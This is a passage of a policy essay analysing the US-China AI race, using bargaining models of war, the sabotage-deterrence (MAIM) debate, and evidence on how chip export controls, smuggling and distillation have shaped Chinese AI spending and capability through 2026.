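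Suppose two countries share benefits worth 10 this year and 90 over all later years. If they fought a war, each would lose 10 and the winner would get all the benefits. The follower would have an even chance of winning if it attacked now, so attacking is worth half of 100, minus 10, or 40.

If the follower waits until the leader has much better AI, its chance of winning a war drops to 20 percent. A war would then be worth only 8 to it (20 percent of 90, minus 10), so the leader could keep the peace by offering 8. Even if the leader also gave up all of this year's 10, the follower would get only 18 from peace. That is less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks. Both countries would have done better with 50 each, but the leader can't commit to that split.

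If the follower's chance of winning would fall only to 45 percent, it could get 40.5 from peace and would have no reason to attack. A slow or modest widening of the lead is therefore much safer than a sudden one. The follower also has less reason to attack when war would be more destructive. If each country would lose 50 by fighting, perhaps because both had nuclear weapons, attacking would be worth nothing and the follower would accept its decline.

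Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), point out that countries often cause these shifts deliberately, by investing in weapons. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of attack deters the country from making it, and there is no war. If the rival can't see it, the rival may attack on weak evidence, sometimes hitting a country that wasn't arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. AI developers keep their strongest models secret, so a follower could make the same mistake about them.

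In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AI won't enable a country to reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or to block all of its missiles. Defenders have many ways to protect their weapons, he says, and nobody could test such an attack in advance. If he is right, China would have much less reason to attack over an American lead. But in another chapter, Karl Mueller points out that a country could attack just because it wrongly believes a rival is about to gain such an ability.

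In two other chapters, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a slower race would help. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period comes before advanced AI arrives, when countries are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. If Kreps is right, widening a lead could slow the race but increase the risk of war by prolonging the uncertainty.

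Taiwan is the most obvious place for such a war to start, because it makes the most advanced AI chips. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might act against the island if it believed American companies were using those chips to get close to human-level AI. Compute denial could make this more likely, because the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it loses if a war shuts down the factories.

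### Deterring the leader

Contestants may avoid getting ahead if they expect rivals to sabotage the leader. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in experiments with three players, people attacked whoever led before the final round, and players worked less in the early rounds in anticipation. Employers would normally want to prevent this loss of effort, but when effort is wasteful, as in lobbying, the threat of sabotage can be useful.

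*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using a similar threat to restrain AI development. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate others by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), it could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

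Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states will have strong reasons to sabotage such projects whatever anyone proposes. They want to make the threat more predictable through inspections, graduated warnings and talks about what would provoke an attack.

This is almost the reverse of discouragement, because the leader slows down for fear that the follower will attack. A bigger lead makes an attack more likely, so a government that tried to calm the race by getting further ahead could provoke the sabotage that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary.

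Critics doubt that the threat would work as well as nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable while AI improves gradually. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists a clear red line among the things that make nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a usable line, and that vague threats can also deter. They note that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response.

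AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that it is hard to see what a rival is doing. A country might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack needlessly. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this is dangerous but blame the race rather than their proposal, and they expect inspections to help. In *Known Unknowns*, deterrence keeps the peace when each side can see what the other is building, which supports their case for inspections. But countries that distrust each other enough to threaten sabotage may not let inspectors in.

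Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, also question whether the threat of sabotage is enough to deter the leader, since a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. Suppose Ana must spend another 30 to finish a project that would win her 100 unless Ben stops her. She does better to continue unless the chance of sabotage is above 70 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined leader would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

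In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that the threat restrains the United States and about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. They are one researcher's judgments, but even a much lower chance of the second outcome would be a serious drawback of widening the lead.

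Delaney thinks China might not attack, partly because it may expect to catch up quickly by copying American advances. A wide and lasting lead would remove that reason. In the earlier example, the follower that faces no penalty for losing is less likely to sabotage its rival when the gap is wide, but a follower that fears domination may be more likely to do so because it has no better way to protect itself.

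Researchers also disagree about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them so heavily that rivals see it as a grave escalation. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want to make the AI industry more resilient, which they expect to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. That might well prevent an attack, but it would also remove the follower's means of slowing the leader down.

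Restraint may not require sabotage. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sometimes keep each other to a safe pace by threatening to go back to racing. That threat works only if the follower is strong enough to make the race dangerous again, and compute denial would weaken the follower.

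## What chip export controls have done to the race

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence about compute denial. Over that time China has run short of computing power, but both Chinese and American spending on chips and AI have grown.

### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, began by requiring licenses to export the most powerful AI chips and the equipment that makes advanced chips. The limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, therefore made versions for China that calculated as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly.

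The Bureau restricted those versions too in late 2023. It also began requiring a license to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied.

In December 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data, to its export controls. A month later the Biden administration issued its broadest rule, the diffusion framework. Its main parts, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, were worldwide license requirements for advanced chips and controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of closed AI models. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced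 that it would not enforce the framework.

In April 2025 the new administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits, then allowed them again that summer. In November, during a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended a rule that had extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates.

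In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy from presuming that licenses for such chips would be refused to reviewing each application separately. It limited shipments of each chip to China to half the number that American customers had received. Exporters also had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for American customers.

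Those conditions matter for the speed of the race because a ban that diverts chips from the follower to the leader can widen the lead without slowing progress at the frontier. The January rule allowed chip sales to China only if American buyers had priority.

The rules tightened again in November 2026, amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the changes, which took effect on November 19:

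- Exporters need a license to supply a data center if they know it will give Chinese companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022.
- Data centers that already provide that much have 90 days to obtain a license.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a license, with an exception for American companies.
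- The Bureau formally repealed most of the diffusion framework.

Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill on remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for chip sales to China, having the Commerce Department track chips, and making allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on chipmaking equipment. Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett promised tighter controls if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

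These reversals weaken the argument that export controls will discourage China from racing. A follower gives up only if it expects to stay behind, and Beijing has watched Washington drop one rule, suspend another and sell exemptions from a third. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the controls are temporary, or that China can bargain them away.

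### What supporters want from a lead

Supporters of the controls rarely claim that China will lose interest in AI. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses instead on China's capacity to build it, and argues that the controls are about AI rather than semiconductors themselves because the most advanced systems need enormous computing power.

The Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar case against selling the H200. It calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The January rule would probably have prevented sales on that scale, because American customers would have had to buy six million H200s first. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only about 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025.

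Anthropic supports keeping an American lead in AI, both for security and to gain time. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, estimated that lead at six to nine months (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He said it could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese companies had not used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic urged tighter export controls.

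Amodei's September essay on pacing the frontier made the same request. It asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports. The slowdown itself would come in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
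2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei argues that this would give labs time for safety work without giving up the American lead. The slowdown comes from agreements, and the lead only makes it feasible. Anthropic committed itself to only the first step because the second needs its American rivals to join, so a lead over China is not enough to let one lab slow down on its own.

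According to Stan, China's commerce ministry treated the essay as more evidence that Washington wants to dominate AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants both to slow China down and to have it cooperate on pacing. These aims conflict because a wider lead can make the follower less willing to keep an agreement. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to favor restrictions, though they might still be a good idea.

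Within days, Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). This is a serious problem for the buffer reason, which works only if the leader uses its lead to be careful. The government that controls chip exports would rather keep its lead than give some of it up to be careful.

### How short of computing power China is

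Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far wider because each Nvidia chip is much faster. Huawei's output will have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total, which will equal 23 million H100s. Even with the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei reaches only 6 percent.

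The same gap appears in individual data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated from Huawei's sales which chips would fill them. They estimate a capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceX data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

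China isn't short of data center buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 data centers there, with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. That total includes centers that do no AI work.

| Measure | China | United States | China's figure as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 (Huawei, Nvidia) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
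| Computing power of those chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million | 4% |
| Large AI data center (Horinger, Colossus 2), in H100s | 81,000 | about 1.1 million | 7% |
| All data-center capacity, end of 2026 | over 24 GW | 56 GW | 43% |

(Nvidia sells chips worldwide, so its output overstates what American labs receive. Huawei is also not the only Chinese chip designer.)

Memory is the tightest bottleneck. By Epoch AI's estimate, about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in, and the stockpile will run out during the year. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Controls on chipmaking equipment also keep Huawei's manufacturer from making circuits as dense as those in Nvidia's chips.

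Without export controls, Huawei would probably still trail Nvidia, as most chip companies do, but Chinese labs could buy Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects the labs to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. So the controls explain much of the labs' chip shortage, though not all of Huawei's weakness.

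Epoch AI's figures also give a rough estimate of the cost handicap. If Huawei's best 2026 chip costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, Nvidia's chip provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. In the contests between Ana and Ben, a handicap of 3.4 would cut total effort by 71 percent in the all-pay auction and by 30 percent in the lottery contest. The true handicap is probably smaller. The two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, which matters more than arithmetic for some work, and AI developers also pay for electricity and researchers, which the controls don't make more expensive.

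Even at the higher price, Chinese companies can't buy as many chips as they want, which the price comparison leaves out. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). When chips are this scarce, supply limits how fast Chinese labs can work. A slightly less determined lab would buy just as many chips, because it would still want more than it could get.

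### Ways around the controls

Chinese labs have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is about five times the capacity of the AI buildings at Horinger. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s, slightly more than everything Huawei will produce in 2026.

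Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The trade category also includes ordinary servers that China can buy legally. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose full estimate relies on private data, so outsiders can check only part of it.

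Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that before the November rule they could rent without limit, even chips that nobody could legally ship to China. There is no public figure for how much they rented. This is a large gap in the evidence, because a lab that loses access to chips at home but rents the same chips in Malaysia has lost very little.

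A follower can distill the leader's models without having the leader's chips. Chhabra said that nearly all of China's leading labs were distilling American models, and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped them do it. By his figures, distillation has cut the American lead in half. Anthropic has an interest in blaming distillation, but Chhabra's account fits Gan's model, in which most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's knowledge.

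It would also change how useful a lead is. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other channels. They argue that anyone who wants American labs to slow down should ask how large the gap would be after a slowdown. If Chinese labs depend heavily on copying, they would slow down too, as the follower does in Gan's model when the leader pauses.

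### How far behind Chinese models are

A 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the current AI gap between the US and China at 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, reports a difference in performance of about 3 percent, the smallest on record.

The gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the task, and a lab that is nearly level in everyday use can be far behind in an ability that governments care about a great deal, such as hacking. In July 2026, the American and British governments' AI testing institutes examined the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. It scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One test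 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) required models to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

After four years of controls, most estimates still put Chinese labs within about a year of the frontier. The controls may nevertheless have kept them from getting closer or overtaking. Several forecasters also expect the gap to grow now that Washington is restricting remote access and American labs are blocking distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months, and Tao cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. Both appeared within two weeks of the November rule, before anyone could have seen its effect.

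### Whether anyone spent less

China's government and companies raised their budgets after most of the major tightenings of the chip export controls, which suggests that the controls did not discourage them.

Purchases of chipmaking equipment in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Some of this was stockpiling by companies that expected further restrictions, so China's long-run demand grew less than these figures suggest. In May 2024, about seven months after the Bureau revised its rules, the Chinese government set up a third national fund for semiconductors. At 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, it was as large as the first two funds combined.

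Chinese technology companies also spent more. Tencent roughly tripled its capital spending in 2024, to 77 billion yuan. In February 2025, a month after the diffusion framework, Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on computing and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten years.

Tencent's capital spending fell to 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, from 17 billion a year earlier. The company told investors that it couldn't get enough AI chips and that its strategy hadn't changed, which suggests that it was short of capacity rather than discouraged.

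Plans for the rest of the decade are larger still. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry is aiming for a big expansion of AI computing by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. It also describes a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at one site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so the project would need half of that year's supply. Announced plans don't always become spending, especially when the chips for them may not exist, but they show that nobody is preparing to withdraw from the race.

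Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a license. A company that expects Washington to change its policy again has good reason to build its systems around a supplier it can keep, so avoiding American chips isn't a sign of giving up.

Much of the new Chinese spending goes toward removing the handicap. The simple models leave this out because Ben's costs in them are fixed. If Ben could pay to bring his costs back down, a bigger handicap would give him more reason to do so, and his total spending might rise even if he spent less on drawings. This effect could be large because chip factories are expensive. A China that makes its own chips would also be harder to slow down later.

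American companies haven't slowed down either. Their capital spending has grown rapidly despite their wide lead over China, which is unsurprising because their closest rivals are each other. China's planned $532 billion comes to about $106 billion a year, roughly a seventh of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend in 2026.

### What the companies did with their research

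The controls seem to have changed what Chinese labs study more than how hard they try. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the clearest example. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower data exchange between chips. To compensate, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while they waited for data. They also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which takes less computing power.

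Many labs now work on efficiency. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese-made chips running popular models and beginning to train new ones, and predicts that the change in hardware will affect training techniques. According to Huxiu, Chinese models can cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as comparable American ones, partly because their developers use computing power more efficiently. However, American labs also want cheaper models, so DeepSeek might have done much of the same research even with unlimited chips. Once a lab publishes a more efficient method, as DeepSeek did, American labs can use it on their much larger supply of chips. In that case, denying chips to the follower could even slightly speed up progress at the frontier.

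Some statistical evidence is available, but none of it isolates AI labs. In *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) used patents from both countries to measure how far their technologies diverged over the first two decades of the century. In fields where the technologies had diverged more, Chinese companies produced more patents but were less productive and had lower market values. This is consistent with a follower doing more research and getting less from it. But the finding is a correlation, and nearly all the data predate the chip controls.

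Controls also affect the companies that lose customers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024) followed American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls didn't cover, and showed no sign of finding replacements at home or in friendly countries. Their combined market value fell by $130 billion, and their profits, employment and bank loans also fell. Losses like these could slow the leader's research, but probably not at a company like Nvidia in 2026, which could sell its chips to other buyers.

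### Why the record can't isolate the effect

AI became far more valuable over the same four years that Chinese spending rose, so the rise in spending doesn't disprove the discouragement argument.

Suppose the prize in the all-pay auction rises from 100 to 1,000 while Ben's cost handicap goes from nothing to 3.4. Total effort rises from 100 to 294. Without the handicap it would have risen to 1,000, so the handicap prevented about 70 percent of the spending. But an observer who saw only that spending had nearly tripled would conclude that the handicap had discouraged nobody. Similarly, a China that ignored the American lead might have tripled its spending simply because AI was worth more, and its budgets would look the same as those of a China that the lead had discouraged.

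To measure how much the controls raised China's chip spending, we would need to know what China would have spent without them, and there is no good comparison. Companies in Europe and Japan could buy Nvidia's chips throughout, but their governments weren't competing with the United States for the lead in AI. China's own past is little help either, since Beijing set up its first semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the controls began, and some of the later increase would have happened anyway.

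It is also unclear when the controls take effect. Huawei stockpiled foreign memory chips during 2024 and 2025 and is using up the last of them in 2026, so the December 2024 restrictions may not have their full effect until 2027. By then, their effects will be hard to separate from those of the November 2026 rule. The periods of looser controls don't clearly show the effect of loosening either, because some Chinese buyers had already turned away from American chips when Washington began to allow H200 sales.

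The new limits on remote access may offer the best test so far of whether export controls discourage Chinese companies or only leave them short of computing power. Some of these companies rent most of their computing power abroad, while others rely on chips they already own, so the limits should affect the first group much more. If the companies that lose access also cut back on hiring researchers and on other spending that is still open to them, that would be some evidence that the controls have discouraged them. If they keep hiring and compete harder for Huawei's chips, the shortage is probably all that is slowing them down.
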